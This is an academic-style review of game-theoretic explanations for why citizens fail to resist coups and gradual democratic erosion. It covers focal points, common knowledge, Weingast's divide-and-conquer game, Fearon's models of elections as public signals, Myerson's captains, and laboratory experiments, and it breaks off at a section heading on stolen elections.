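# Bright lines and focal points in coordinating resistance to power grabs

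## Coups, slow erosion and the problem of resisting together

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government removes the constraints that keep it answerable to citizens. These constraints include the rules on who can vote, who can run for office, who can make the executive hand over information and who can block it when it acts alone (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*). They can disappear overnight, as in a military takeover, or over a decade through statutes, appointments and referendums. The slow version is harder to explain. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, find it puzzling that small steps can lead to a catastrophe without the people it will hurt reacting in time.

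Perhaps people fail to see where the steps lead. *Subversion by Stealth* (2019), a chapter of Adam Przeworski's book *Crises of Democracy*, leans toward this explanation. It argues that a government can monopolize power by constitutional means alone, and that opposition works only if citizens look ahead to the cumulative result. Or perhaps people do see where the steps lead but tolerate them because they like the leader, which is one of the two routes that Luo and Przeworski model. Another family of theories, developed in large part by Barry Weingast and James Fearon, holds that people may see a transgression (an act by which a power holder breaks a limit on its power), object to it, and still do nothing because each of them doubts that the others will act. On this view, rulers respect limits only as long as they expect people to resist transgressions together.

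### The sudden way and the slow way

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of executive power, usually by soldiers or other members of the state elite who remove the sitting leader. In a self-coup, the sitting leader suspends the constitution and takes the powers of other institutions all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Incremental erosion is the removal of limits on an elected ruler in many small steps, often lawful in form. The term "erosion" is still in common use, but Grillo and colleagues have a good reason to avoid it, because it suggests a spontaneous process when somebody with a goal chooses each step.

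Coups used to be the main worry. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) plotted coups in the world's democracies from 1950 to 2014 and found that a democracy's chance of facing one had fallen far below its 1960s level. It reached a low after 1995 and rose slightly toward the end of the next decade. Self-coups also became rarer. She lists five in the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia, Haiti) and, among democracies, only Niger's between 2000 and 2013. Her data end in 2014, so they can't show whether coups have become more common since.

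Most of the remaining coups were what Bermeo calls promissory coups, in which the plotters present the ouster as a defence of democracy and promise elections soon. Their share of successful coups rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterward. Twelve such coups succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, and she found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights after only one, Lesotho's. Still, the promise of elections makes it harder to recognise the coup as a seizure of power, and judges, legislators and crowds have often backed coups of this kind.

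Meanwhile elected leaders were using a slower method, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. An elected executive weakens the checks on its power one by one, making each change by vote or lawful decree so that it can claim a democratic mandate for them all. Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges and control the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Some of the government's measures were awkward to oppose because they also weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor.

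Incremental erosion includes both aggrandizement and what Bermeo calls strategic election manipulation, which often occur together. In strategic manipulation, incumbents bias the election long before polling day, through media access, voter registration or friendly electoral commissions, so little on the day itself looks like fraud.

Bermeo observes that slow slides often lack "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action", which is how the coordination theory explains why people find these methods so hard to fight. But she also gives a second reason, that aggrandizement happens where a majority in favour of it is already forming. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, and the assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Many Ecuadorians presumably wanted roughly what they got. Haggard, in *The Anatomy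 of Democratic Backsliding*, likewise treats the incremental nature of abuses, which "divide and disorient oppositions", as one mechanism alongside polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature. So even if the coordination theory is right, it may be only part of the explanation.

The legal scholars Huq and Ginsburg draw a similar distinction in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*. Authoritarian reversion is a rapid and near-complete collapse, usually through a coup or the abuse of emergency powers. Constitutional retrogression is a slow decay of competitive elections, the rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. They use the second term only when all three decay together, because they doubt that damage to one alone would endanger democratic competition as a whole. Most of the countries on their list of the longest-lived democracies to fall had coups (Greece after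 51 years, Uruguay after 31, Chile after 18), but in Venezuela, after 49 years, one party consolidated its dominance.

Complete collapse is less common than partial decline. Huq and Ginsburg cite a 2011 study by Gero Erdmann that found 53 cases of backsliding over thirty years, only five of which went from democracy to authoritarian rule. Kaufman (2025) complains that studies of outright collapse leave out the many more episodes that stopped short of it. A partial decline is not necessarily slow, though Bermeo thinks gradual change is more likely to end in a hybrid regime, part democratic and part not.

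Huq and Ginsburg acknowledge that nobody can say exactly when retrogression has happened. Each step may look harmless or even justified on its own, and the damage comes only from their sum. They compare this to a heap of sand, where no single grain marks the point at which the heap begins. They test their definition on the New Deal, the expansion of the US federal government in the 1930s under Franklin Roosevelt, who tried to pack the Supreme Court with new appointees and broke the custom that presidents serve at most two terms. They conclude that it was not retrogression, because elections stayed competitive and speech rights held, but they accept that readers may disagree. Citizens judging a reform as it happens, without a written definition or eighty years of hindsight, are even less likely to agree.

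### Why nobody wants to go first

When a ruler does something bad enough that most people would like to stop it, each of them still has to decide whether to protest. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, gives the example of a president who has declared martial law and suspended elections, and notes that even then no one wants to be the lone dissident in the street. Someone who protests alone faces arrest or worse and changes nothing, but in a large enough crowd the same person runs less risk and may help bring the president down.

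As an invented example, suppose the police in a capital can break up any crowd smaller than 50,000, and 200,000 residents would gladly join a protest that succeeds but would hate to be in one that fails. A resident who expects 500 others to turn out should stay home, while one who expects 150,000 should go, even if both have the same opinion of the president.

This situation has two stable outcomes, which game theorists call equilibria, meaning that no single person could do better by switching while the others carry on as before. If all 200,000 expect the rest to come, they all come and are glad they did. If they expect the rest to stay home, they all stay home, because going out alone would achieve nothing. Everyone in the example prefers the outcome in which they all come. They may even all know that everyone prefers it, but as Ingham points out, that is still not enough to bring it about.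 Fear that the others will stay home can be self-fulfilling, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

Ingham uses the term "conditional defenders" for people like these, who will resist a transgression only if they expect enough others to join. The argument needs many of them. It fails in a country full of free-riders, who value democracy but would rather leave the resisting to others, or of partisans, who are happy to see their own side break the rules. Ingham also allows for versions of the theory in which the resisters who matter are generals, judges or party leaders, who face the same problem when they can stop a ruler only by acting together.

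The ruler is also guessing at the same turnout. A president who expects the full crowd has reason to leave office after losing an election, but one who expects empty streets may stay. A rule is self-enforcing when those in power keep it out of this kind of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The protection it gives then depends on what people expect of each other, and the theory has to explain what could move 200,000 people from one outcome to the other when they cannot make a pact.

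### Focal points and common knowledge

People who cannot agree on a plan beforehand can still make the same choice if one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people, many of them students, how they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central station. Many other places and times would have worked just as well if both people had picked them. An option like the clock is called a focal point because people pick it expecting others to do the same.

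Schelling later explained the answer in an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2005). In the 1950s he was teaching at Yale, most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, couples often met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. The clock was an obvious choice because students shared a way of life, and it stopped being one when that way of life ended. Constitutional limits may work similarly, in that a limit one generation sees as the obvious place to make a stand could mean little to the next.

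A missed appointment wastes an hour, but a failed protest can have much worse consequences. Someone deciding whether to face the police has to be fairly sure that others will join her, and they have to be fairly sure that she will join them. The theory therefore relies on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave his own definition in 1976.

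The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example. Every student in a class knows that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says openly that Peter told him he would be late again. The students already knew Peter would be late, but now each also knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on.

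Now suppose that, instead of an instructor being late, a president plans to cancel an election. If every resident hears of the plan from a friend, each has a private signal, something a person learns without knowing what others have learned. All of them may be furious and still expect nobody else to protest. If the president announces the plan on television while the whole country is watching, the announcement is a public signal, an event that everyone can observe and knows the others observe. Knowing what others know matters because Maria will go out to protest only if she expects Tomás to go, and he will go only if he expects her to. She therefore has to consider what he thinks she will do, and he has to consider what she thinks he thinks. Serious doubt at any of these levels gives both of them a reason to stay home.

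No country of millions has common knowledge in the strict sense. Ingham instead uses approximate common knowledge, in which almost everyone is confident of a fact, confident that almost everyone else is, and so on. People can reach it even without knowing any law. If the politicians who would always object to an illegal act have kept quiet, an ordinary citizen can safely infer that the act was legal, and can infer that other citizens are drawing the same conclusion.

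### What makes a line bright

A bright line is a limit so clear that almost everyone would agree on whether a ruler had crossed it. Plain wording helps because it leaves partisans less room to read the rule their own way, but people must also be able to see the facts. Ingham gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an opposition politician with a crime. Everyone may agree that prosecutors must not choose their targets by party. Whether this one did so depends on how strong the evidence is and whether he would have charged an ally on the same evidence, which outsiders can hardly check. They can much more easily check whether an election was held, because they can see whether the polls opened on the scheduled day.

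An unwritten rule can be a bright line. As Ingham notes, no formal law obliges the British Crown to choose a prime minister who can command a majority in the House of Commons. But if the king appointed somebody else, most of Britain would know by that evening that he had broken the rules. Written rules can also fail to provide a bright line. Erdoğan's changes to the Constitutional Court went through a referendum, so an observer who checked only whether the government had followed the legal procedure would have found no violation.

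A bright line can restrain a ruler only if people expect one another to treat a crossing as the moment to act. The line then serves as a focal point for resistance as well as a test of conduct. Clarity alone is not enough to make people resist. Speed limits are clear, for example, but drivers routinely exceed them without provoking protests.

The claim to be tested is that when a ruler crosses a bright line in public, conditional defenders have good grounds to expect one another to resist, so they can coordinate, and a ruler who foresees this holds back. If the violation is unclear, or comes in pieces too small for anyone to be sure that others have noticed and minded, the same people with the same wishes would be unable to coordinate, and the ruler would go ahead. Coups are supposed to be the first kind of violation and incremental erosion the second. Because the claim depends on what people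 know about each other, it would be in doubt if citizens who all agreed that their ruler had crossed a line, and knew that they agreed, did not resist because they preferred that ruler to the alternative.

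## How citizens agree on which acts to resist

In the example of the capital, all 200,000 residents want the same thing, so each only has to guess whether the others will turn up. Few rulers face a public that united. Most abuses hurt some people more than others, and a ruler can share the proceeds with the people he leaves alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this difficulty as a game in which citizens must coordinate to police their rights but face asymmetries that they will struggle to resolve without help.

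### A ruler and two groups

The game has three players: a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can respect everyone's rights, transgress against both groups, or transgress against one and give the other a share of what he takes. Each group then decides whether to acquiesce or to challenge him, without knowing what the other will do. A group that challenges him suffers some loss whether or not the challenge works, and it works only if both groups take part.

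*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses its own payoffs in a laboratory version of the game. Gains and losses are measured against a round in which the ruler leaves both groups alone. A group loses 6 when the ruler exploits it, but he gains only 3 because half of what he takes is lost. He can give 1 of those 3 to the other group to buy its support. Each group that challenges him loses 1 by doing so.

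| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He exploits both, and neither challenges | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He exploits A and pays B, and neither challenges | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He exploits A and pays B, and only A challenges | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| He exploits A and pays B, and both challenge | worse off | −1 | −1 |

If he exploits two groups at once, they are in the same position as the residents of the capital. Each will give up 1 to avoid losing 6 if it expects the other to do the same, so they may resist together.

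If he exploits A and pays B, even that chance disappears. B is 1 ahead if it does nothing and 1 behind if it joins a successful challenge, so it stays out. A expects this and stays out too. A promise from B to help would make no difference, because B would have no reason to keep it.

When selfish players meet only once, the game has three equilibria (leaving aside those in which players choose at random). The ruler exploits both groups, exploits A and pays B, or exploits B and pays A. Respecting everyone's rights is not an equilibrium, because the ruler can always do better by exploiting one group and paying the other. He earns less that way than by exploiting both, so he has reason to do it only if he fears that exploiting both would unite them.

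### Why a group would give up its share

If the same three players will meet again, B must also consider that it may be the next victim. Weingast showed that sufficiently patient players can then sustain an equilibrium in which the ruler never transgresses. Each group challenges every transgression, whichever group it hurts, as long as the other has always done the same. If a group ever stands aside, the other never helps it again. The ruler leaves both groups alone unless one has acquiesced to a transgression, after which he exploits both permanently.

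Now suppose he tests this arrangement by exploiting A and offering B its share. If B accepts, it gets 1 and saves the 1 that a challenge would have cost, so it is 2 better off today than if it had helped A. But it will lose 6 in every later round. How much those later losses matter depends on B's discount factor, written δ, which is the weight B gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. A loss of 6 in every later round is equivalent to losing 6δ/(1 − δ) today. B therefore resists if

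6δ/(1 − δ) > 2, which means δ > 1/4.

This is the threshold that Cason and Mui report for their payoffs. B defends A's rights because it will want A's help later, so it can meet the threshold without any sympathy for A.

Repeated dealings with his citizens would not be enough on their own to make a ruler keep his word. A shopkeeper who cheats customers loses their business, but *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) points out that most citizens cannot leave a ruler who breaks his word, because emigrating is costly. They need a credible threat to depose him, so each group of citizens has to care about how the other will treat it in future.

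Patience doesn't guarantee this outcome either. Cason and Mui note that the repeated game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler exploits A forever. B takes its share each time, and A doesn't resist because it expects no help from B. Joint resistance also requires B to believe that it could be the next victim, which a loyal supporter of the ruler's party may never believe.

### Choosing the same list of violations

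A promise to challenge every transgression is useful only if both groups have the same acts in mind. Imagine a kingdom where the landowners believe the king may not take an estate without a trial, and the merchants believe he may not sell monopolies. The king seizes an estate. The merchants think he is punishing a troublesome lord and do nothing. The landowners conclude that the merchants have abandoned them, so when the king later sells the wine trade to a favourite, they do nothing in return. Each group kept its promise as it understood it, but neither will trust the other again.

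Leeson and Suarez add that some citizens may not know what the ruler promised, and that some groups may have no reason to fight for a limit because it does nothing for them or even harms them.

The landowners and merchants could try to negotiate, but each group would want the list of violations that protects it best. Several lists might work if everyone expected everyone else to act on them, and the two groups may have no obvious way to choose among them. Schelling's students had the same difficulty choosing where to meet in New York, except that they didn't care which place it was.

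A constitution can make one list of acts to resist stand out. If a public document forbids the king both to take land without trial and to sell monopolies, each group gets a protection it wants and learns which acts the other will resist. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes the constitutions in Weingast's earlier theory as self-enforcing pacts among groups that differ. It also describes newer work on law as a focal point, in which legal institutions announce one equilibrium of a coordination game. An elite pact, which is a bargain between the leaders of rival groups, can serve the same purpose without a full constitution if the leaders can get their followers to honor it.

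In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), Weingast observes that constitutions often come out of crises. One plausible reason is that after a crisis, both groups may have recently been victims, so each can more easily see what it would gain from the other's help.

### England, America and Magna Carta

Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. By the early 1680s the country's political class had split into Whigs, who wanted tighter limits on the crown, and Tories, who mostly supported it. Charles II attacked the charters of towns where the Whigs were strong, and most Tories went along. His brother James II then turned on the Tories too, dismissing many who would not help him repeal the laws that kept Catholics out of office. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration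 of Rights of 1689 listed acts that the crown could not lawfully commit, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent.

This fits the game well. Charles exploited one group with the other's support, James alienated both and lost his throne, and the two parties then wrote down a common list of violations. But James faced the army William brought with him as well as his own subjects. The case is also a weak test because Weingast had studied the settlement with Douglass North in 1989, years before he published the game.

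Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which caused repeated crises until the Civil War. They argue that it became self-enforcing again after the Compromise of 1877, but only for white men. The compromise ended the federal army's protection of Black citizens in the South. A constitution can therefore be self-enforcing among the groups strong enough to defend it without protecting everyone else.

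In an example from Leeson and Suarez, King John confirmed a charter in 1201 that granted England's Jews the right to hold land and to live and travel freely. In 1290 Edward I expelled them at the request of barons, who agreed to a new royal tax in exchange. The charter benefited only one small group, so nobody else had a stake in defending it.

They use Magna Carta to check the theory in more detail. They argue that a self-enforcing constitution must set clear and public limits, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. King John accepted the original charter in 1215, after rebel barons had seized London, and within about three months the two sides were at war again.

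The charter served enough groups, with clauses for barons, clergy, knights and towns, and many more for free men in general. But John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests and to return property he had "unjustly" seized, without specifying which customs or seizures he meant. Copies reached only a handful of communities. Another clause let the barons choose twenty-five of their number to form a court, which could seize the king's property if he broke the terms. John got little from the deal beyond a pause in the fighting.

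John died in 1216, leaving the throne to his nine-year-old son, Henry III. Henry's guardian reissued the charter that year without the baronial court or the clauses on seized property, and sheriffs were told to have it read out in the county courts. In 1217 a separate Charter of the Forest set out the forest law in detail. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his remaining lands in France, and the barons paid for it in return for another reissue. Several later kings confirmed that version unchanged.

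This comparison is useful because the country was the same and the charter changed in ways that should matter under the theory. But John had also died, and the rebels were close to defeat by 1217, so the better terms may not fully explain the peace. The 1225 charter also did not end the conflict for good, since Henry's barons went to war with him again in 1264.

In 1215 the barons could still act together despite the vague clauses, so the failure also differs from the one that the coordination theory usually predicts. Leeson and Suarez think the barons may have agreed among themselves on what the clauses meant, and that the dispute was with the king. A small group of magnates can settle on a common reading by talking to one another, but a large population would find that much harder. Vague limits may therefore be more dangerous when resistance depends on the public rather than a small elite.

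### When the ruler's own supporters must coordinate

Every ruler depends on a small elite. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies the supporters, whom he calls captains, who help a leader win and defend power. They take the risks of battle first and collect their reward afterward, when the leader needs them less urgently. A captain therefore has to judge whether a leader who wins will reward him as promised.

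If a leader's captains deal with him separately and never talk to each other, he can cheat one and lose only that one's support. Myerson calls such a leader absolute. This makes him weaker, because few people will fight for someone who can so easily break his promises. He can recruit more supporters by gathering his captains in a court where they all hear about it when he cheats any of them. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains respond by refusing to fight when the next challenger appears. In a strong court, their loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once and the leader falls.

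In Myerson's numerical example, the realm yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. In equilibrium, each side has thirty captains, and the winner pays each of his captains 2.5 a year, which takes up 75 of the 90. By Myerson's formulas, a leader who keeps paying his captains can expect future income worth 100 today.

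A leader with a weak court could instead stop paying and keep all 90 a year until the next challenger defeated him, which would be worth 360. The captains can foresee this, so none of them would join him. With a strong court he would get nothing by cheating, so they can believe his promise, and he is better off for having created a body that can remove him.

The captains must also be confident in one another. A leader with only six captains, facing a rival with thirty, could not attract even those six by offering them all the revenue, because they would be too likely to lose.

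What a leader's supporters count as cheating depends on their shared expectations. Myerson argues that a leader may be afraid to break a formal constitution if his supporters would see that as similar to cheating one of them, especially if he regularly proclaimed his obedience to it while winning their trust. Written limits could then restrain him without mass protest. But his supporters may not care how he treats people they consider outsiders, which leaves those people as exposed as England's Jews were in 1290, when Edward I expelled them.

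A leader can also try to stop the captains from coordinating. Myerson acknowledges that rulers such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their own courtiers, and that a tyrant can protect himself by spreading suspicion among them. He treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader, but they are also the cases in which people most needed the captains' check on the leader to work.

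### Playing the game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had university students play Weingast's game for money. They recruited 144 subjects for an earlier one-shot study, *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007), and another 378 for 42 sessions of the repeated game. Each session lasted about fifty rounds. Each subject was either a leader or one of two responders, and kept that role throughout. Cason and Mui left politics out of the instructions. In each round, the leader picked one of four squares and each responder picked X or Y. All three then saw what the others had done and earned.

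In the one-shot version, the experimenters formed new groups at random after every round. In the repeated versions, the same three people stayed together for all fifty rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. Before choosing X or Y, some responders could also message each other their intended choice. The leader could not see these messages, and responders did not have to follow through on them.

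Leaders learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, when leaders tried to exploit both responders at once, the responders successfully resisted together 69 percent of the time. After that, 95.5 percent of transgressions hurt one responder and paid the other.

In the one-shot game, leaders transgressed in 92.5 percent of the later rounds without messages and 75.3 percent with them. Keeping the same group together for fifty rounds without messages reduced the rate to 67.4 percent, which is not significantly different from the effect of messages alone. Shorter repetition reduced it less, to 79.8 percent in the eight-round groups and 87.9 percent when a die decided the ending. That last rate was not a significant improvement on the one-shot game. Leaders transgressed least, in under 45 percent of the later rounds, when the responders had both messages and fifty rounds together.

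If everyone were selfish, messages should have made no difference in the one-shot game, because a responder who had received a share would never give it up. Some evidently would, to stop a leader from exploiting somebody else. Messages help the victim find out whether the other responder is one of these people. Joint resistance followed in 48 to 70 percent of cases when both responders signalled an intention to resist, but in at most 4 percent when the responder who stood to gain did not signal one.

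In a later experiment, reported in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui replaced the more restrictive communication with free-form messages, and successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent.

Experiments with students can show whether these incentives affect real people and which changes to the game help them resist. The results don't seem to depend on individuals deciding alone, since Cason and Mui found the same rates of transgression and resistance in a repeated game where groups made every decision. But the students at the American university typically earned 25 to 40 dollars and risked nothing like prison. The neutral instructions also kept out party loyalty, which might lead real citizens to support or oppose a ruler. And a whole country can't coordinate with a single message as two people can,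 a problem Fearon takes up when he extends the theory to many citizens.

The responders in these experiments also knew the payoffs and saw the leader's choice before making their own, so they saw each transgression much more clearly than most citizens ever do. Leaders still usually got away with transgressing. A clear violation is therefore not enough to prompt effective resistance when the ruler can pay some people to accept it. The experiments don't show whether an agreed rule would have helped the responders, because they varied repetition and communication, not the clarity of a constitution.

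Repetition helped less than Weingast's equilibrium might suggest, partly because leaders could also use later rounds against responders who had resisted. In nine of the eight-round groups in which the leader kept transgressing, the responder who had received a share in the first round resisted without the victim's help. In eight of those nine, the leader made that responder the next victim. Someone deciding whether to help a victim therefore had to worry about becoming the next victim, and about whether the person she had helped would help her in return.

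Cason and Mui tested this explanation by shuffling the responders' labels each round, so that the leader could no longer tell who had resisted. This raised joint resistance from 8.4 to 24.8 percent in the later rounds of the eight-round game without messages. They infer that rulers have a motive to make their subjects' conversations visible, and mention a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. A ruler who can read the messages can find out who is willing to resist on someone else's behalf, and punish them first.

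## How elections turn private grievances into a public signal

Citizens of a real country, unlike the responders in Cason and Mui's experiments, mostly know only how the government has treated them and a few people close to them. A shopkeeper knows that an inspector demanded a bribe from her, but she may not know whether he does the same across town, or whether the president gets a cut. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that regular elections make it possible for a large population with such scattered knowledge to threaten a ruler.

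Several earlier theories explained why a ruler might hold elections and obey the results, usually by arguing that the other side would otherwise fight. But he points out that if people can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to revolt, they could presumably use the same threat to demand good government directly, without voting.

Adam Przeworski suggested in 1991 that two parties will accept elections when each does about as well at the polls as it would in a fight. Suppose the rich would win a civil war four times in five, but the war would destroy half of what there is to govern. They are better off with elections if they expect to win more than 40 percent of them. Fearon objects that a coin flip would share out power just as well, without ballots or campaigns. A theory of why democracies last should explain what elections give people that a coin flip could not.

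### When everyone sees what the ruler does

Fearon starts with the easiest case. In each of a series of periods, a ruler divides an amount v, which could stand for money or anything else a government provides, between himself and n citizens. He gives citizen i an amount xᵢ and keeps the rest. All the citizens see the whole division, and each then decides whether to protest, which lowers that citizen's payoff by c. If at least k of them protest, where k is two or more, the ruler loses office and gets nothing from then on. Everyone discounts the next period's payoffs by δ, as in Weingast's game.

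In one equilibrium the ruler always keeps everything and nobody ever protests, because nobody expects others to join in. Fearon calls an equilibrium dictatorial if the citizens get nothing.

They can do better if they all protest whenever the ruler gives any one of them less than an agreed amount. Each has to believe that if they ever fail to respond this way, nobody will protest again and the ruler will take everything. Fearon shows that this arrangement is stable if the payments meet two conditions:

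x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ δv

xᵢ ≥ c(1 − δ)/δ for every citizen i

The first condition makes paying the citizens worthwhile for the ruler. Take v = 100, n = 10, δ = 0.9 and c = 2. The ten citizens can then receive up to 90 a period, or 9 each, which leaves the ruler 10. If he keeps to the deal, getting 10 a period, starting now, is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to him today. If he grabs everything, he gets 100 once and then loses office. The two are equal, so 9 each is the most an equal split can give the citizens. If they held out for 9.50 each, he would keep only 5 a period, worth 50 today, and would take the 100 instead.

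The second condition ensures that protesting is worthwhile for each citizen. With these numbers, each must receive at least 2 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.22, per period. Someone who gets 9 per period would protest, because she gives up 2 now to keep future payments worth 81. Someone who gets 0.10 would not, because her future payments are worth only 0.9.

Fearon suggests that δ could also stand for the chance that no rival overthrows the ruler before the next period. If δ fell to 0.5, the citizens could get at most 5 each, since a ruler who may soon be overthrown has less reason to protect his future income.

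This is Weingast's game with many players, and the citizens defend each other for the same reason his two groups do. But Fearon himself asks, "in a very large population who would notice if I stayed home?" He replies that protest gets safer as crowds grow, and may even be fun, as it was for some people in Ukraine in 2004. If protesting is no burden once k people are out, the second condition no longer applies. He also suggests reading the "citizens" as organised groups, which would notice if one of them stayed away.

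### When each citizen sees only her own share

Now suppose each citizen sees only what she herself receives. The ruler owes ten people 9 each, but he pays only nine of them and gives Maria nothing. Maria protests. The other nine don't know she wasn't paid, so they stay home. One protester is too few to remove the ruler, so he stays in office and keeps the 9 he owed her. Robbing all ten in the same period would be riskier, because they might all protest at once.

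He could do the same to any of the others. So if an arrangement pays any citizen and nobody protests, the ruler has a reason to stop paying that citizen, and the arrangement is not an equilibrium. The only peaceful equilibria are dictatorships, in which citizens get nothing. By "peaceful" Fearon means that no one protests as long as everyone behaves as expected. The result therefore does not rule out that frequent revolts could partly restrain a ruler.

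This version assumes that citizens react only to what the ruler gave them in the current period. Fearon then lets them remember the past and see each other's protests, which makes it possible for all ten citizens to get their full 9. Maria protests alone, the others see her, and they all join her in a second round because each expects that otherwise nobody will ever protest again. Maria protests first because this ruler would pay her about 8.78 a period instead of 9 if she stayed silent, a cut just large enough to make protesting worthwhile.

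Fearon finds this implausible in a large population because it requires that any one person be able to start a revolution. Most people in a city of millions will never hear of a lone protester. Those who do may assume she is one of the few who protest no matter what happens, and the police may remove her before word spreads. If others notice a protest only when more than one person takes part, all peaceful equilibria are dictatorial again, even if citizens remember everything that has happened to them.

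### A fixed date and a public count

Fearon next lets the ruler choose whether to hold an election after dividing the money. If he doesn't hold one, the citizens can protest at once. If he does, each citizen votes for or against him, everyone sees the totals, and he decides whether to step down. If he stays, the citizens can then protest.

In the equilibrium Fearon describes, each citizen votes for the ruler if he paid them the agreed amount and against him if he paid less. Citizens revolt if he cancels the election, or if he loses and refuses to leave. In the simplest version he needs every vote, so if he cheats Maria, he gets nine votes out of ten and must leave office. The citizens can again get 9 each, under the same two conditions on payments as when they all saw everything.

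The election date and the vote count are both public signals. Everyone learns of a cancelled election at the same time, unlike a private grievance.

An election's vote count combines what citizens know separately. A citizen whom the ruler has cheated can report it by voting against him, without the burden of protesting. The ruler himself has to hold the election, because refusing would bring everyone out to protest.

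No real election requires unanimity, and Fearon shows that majority rule can give citizens as much on average as unanimity would. With nine citizens and the same 90 to share, the ruler could pick five of them at random each period and pay them 18 each, and those five would re-elect him. Each citizen would average 10, the same as under an equal split. But if the promised amounts stay the same in every period, he has an incentive to pay only the bare majority whose votes cost him least.

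Elections do not remove the bad equilibrium either. If citizens expect no one to protest over a cancelled vote, the ruler can cancel it safely. Fearon thinks that countries escape this situation through historical accidents that bring out a crowd, repeated experience of such events, and examples abroad. He points out that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about one third in 1989 to almost one half in 1992, and that 18 of the 31 countries that became democratic in those years were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Incomes and cultures change too slowly to account for such a jump, so he finds it more plausible that people in one country learned from another that joint resistance could work. He does not claim that his models explain this spread. Many rulers also lost foreign backing when the Cold War ended, which could have weakened them.

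### Replacing a ruler without a revolt

People may know how badly off they are but not whom to blame. When prices rise or a harvest fails, an honest government looks much like a thieving one. Fearon's third model sets the coordination problem aside by assuming a single citizen who can remove the ruler alone, at a cost of c. Whatever the ruler pays reaches this citizen with probability α and is otherwise lost to bad luck. When the citizen receives nothing, he cannot tell whether the cause was bad luck or theft.

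With v = 100 and δ = 0.9 as before, and α = 0.8 and c = 20, the citizen could average 72 a period if he could see what the ruler did. If he sees only his own welfare, he has to revolt whenever times are bad, which happens one period in five even under an honest ruler. He loses an average of 4 a period to fighting. The revolts also shorten honest rulers' expected time in office, so they have less to lose by stealing, and he has to let them keep a larger share. His average falls to 53.6.

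If the citizen can announce "leave" or "stay" before deciding whether to revolt, a ruler who hears "leave" steps down because he expects the citizen to throw him out otherwise. The citizen no longer has to fight, and his average payoff is 57.6. It doesn't return to 72 because honest rulers still lose their jobs in bad times.

In a large population, an election serves as a public announcement. Fearon writes that the results "draw a line in the sand". Citizens may never learn whether a ruler stole from them, but they can see whether he leaves after losing. A ruler who stays has clearly transgressed, even if nobody could prove the misrule that turned voters against him.

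### Why organised groups find it easier

A few organised groups may be able to coordinate without the election that a mass of individuals needs. Suppose Maria belongs to a dockworkers' union. If the ruler cheats the dockworkers, they can tell each other and vote to strike, and the whole country will notice when the ports close. The miners and the railwaymen then know what has happened, and know that the others know. It is much easier to believe that one protest will bring out everybody else when there are ten unions than when there are ten million strangers. Fearon says that courts, legislatures, clan leaders or the army could play the same role. Myerson's court of captains works in a similar way.

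But groups that can protect themselves may have no reason to protect anyone else. Fearon's first model has other equilibria in which the ruler pays only enough citizens, or groups, to keep himself in office. If any three of the ten could bring him down, three of them could split the 90 equally, leaving nothing for the other seven. The fewer it takes to remove the ruler, the more each insider can get. Fearon sees this pattern in dictatorships that rest on the military and large landowners, and in African states where small groups have often been able to seize power while a mostly rural and ethnically divided population could not unite against them.

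An election may not be enough to remove a ruling faction that controls the army. Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), the published version of the theory, considers a faction that would rather fight than accept defeat at the polls. The winners could offer to pay it to leave quietly, but it may not believe they will pay once it has given up power. A party system can help if today's losers have a real chance of winning later. But voters then have less control over politicians, presumably because losing office punishes politicians less when they can expect to return.

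### Stolen elections and the colour revolutions

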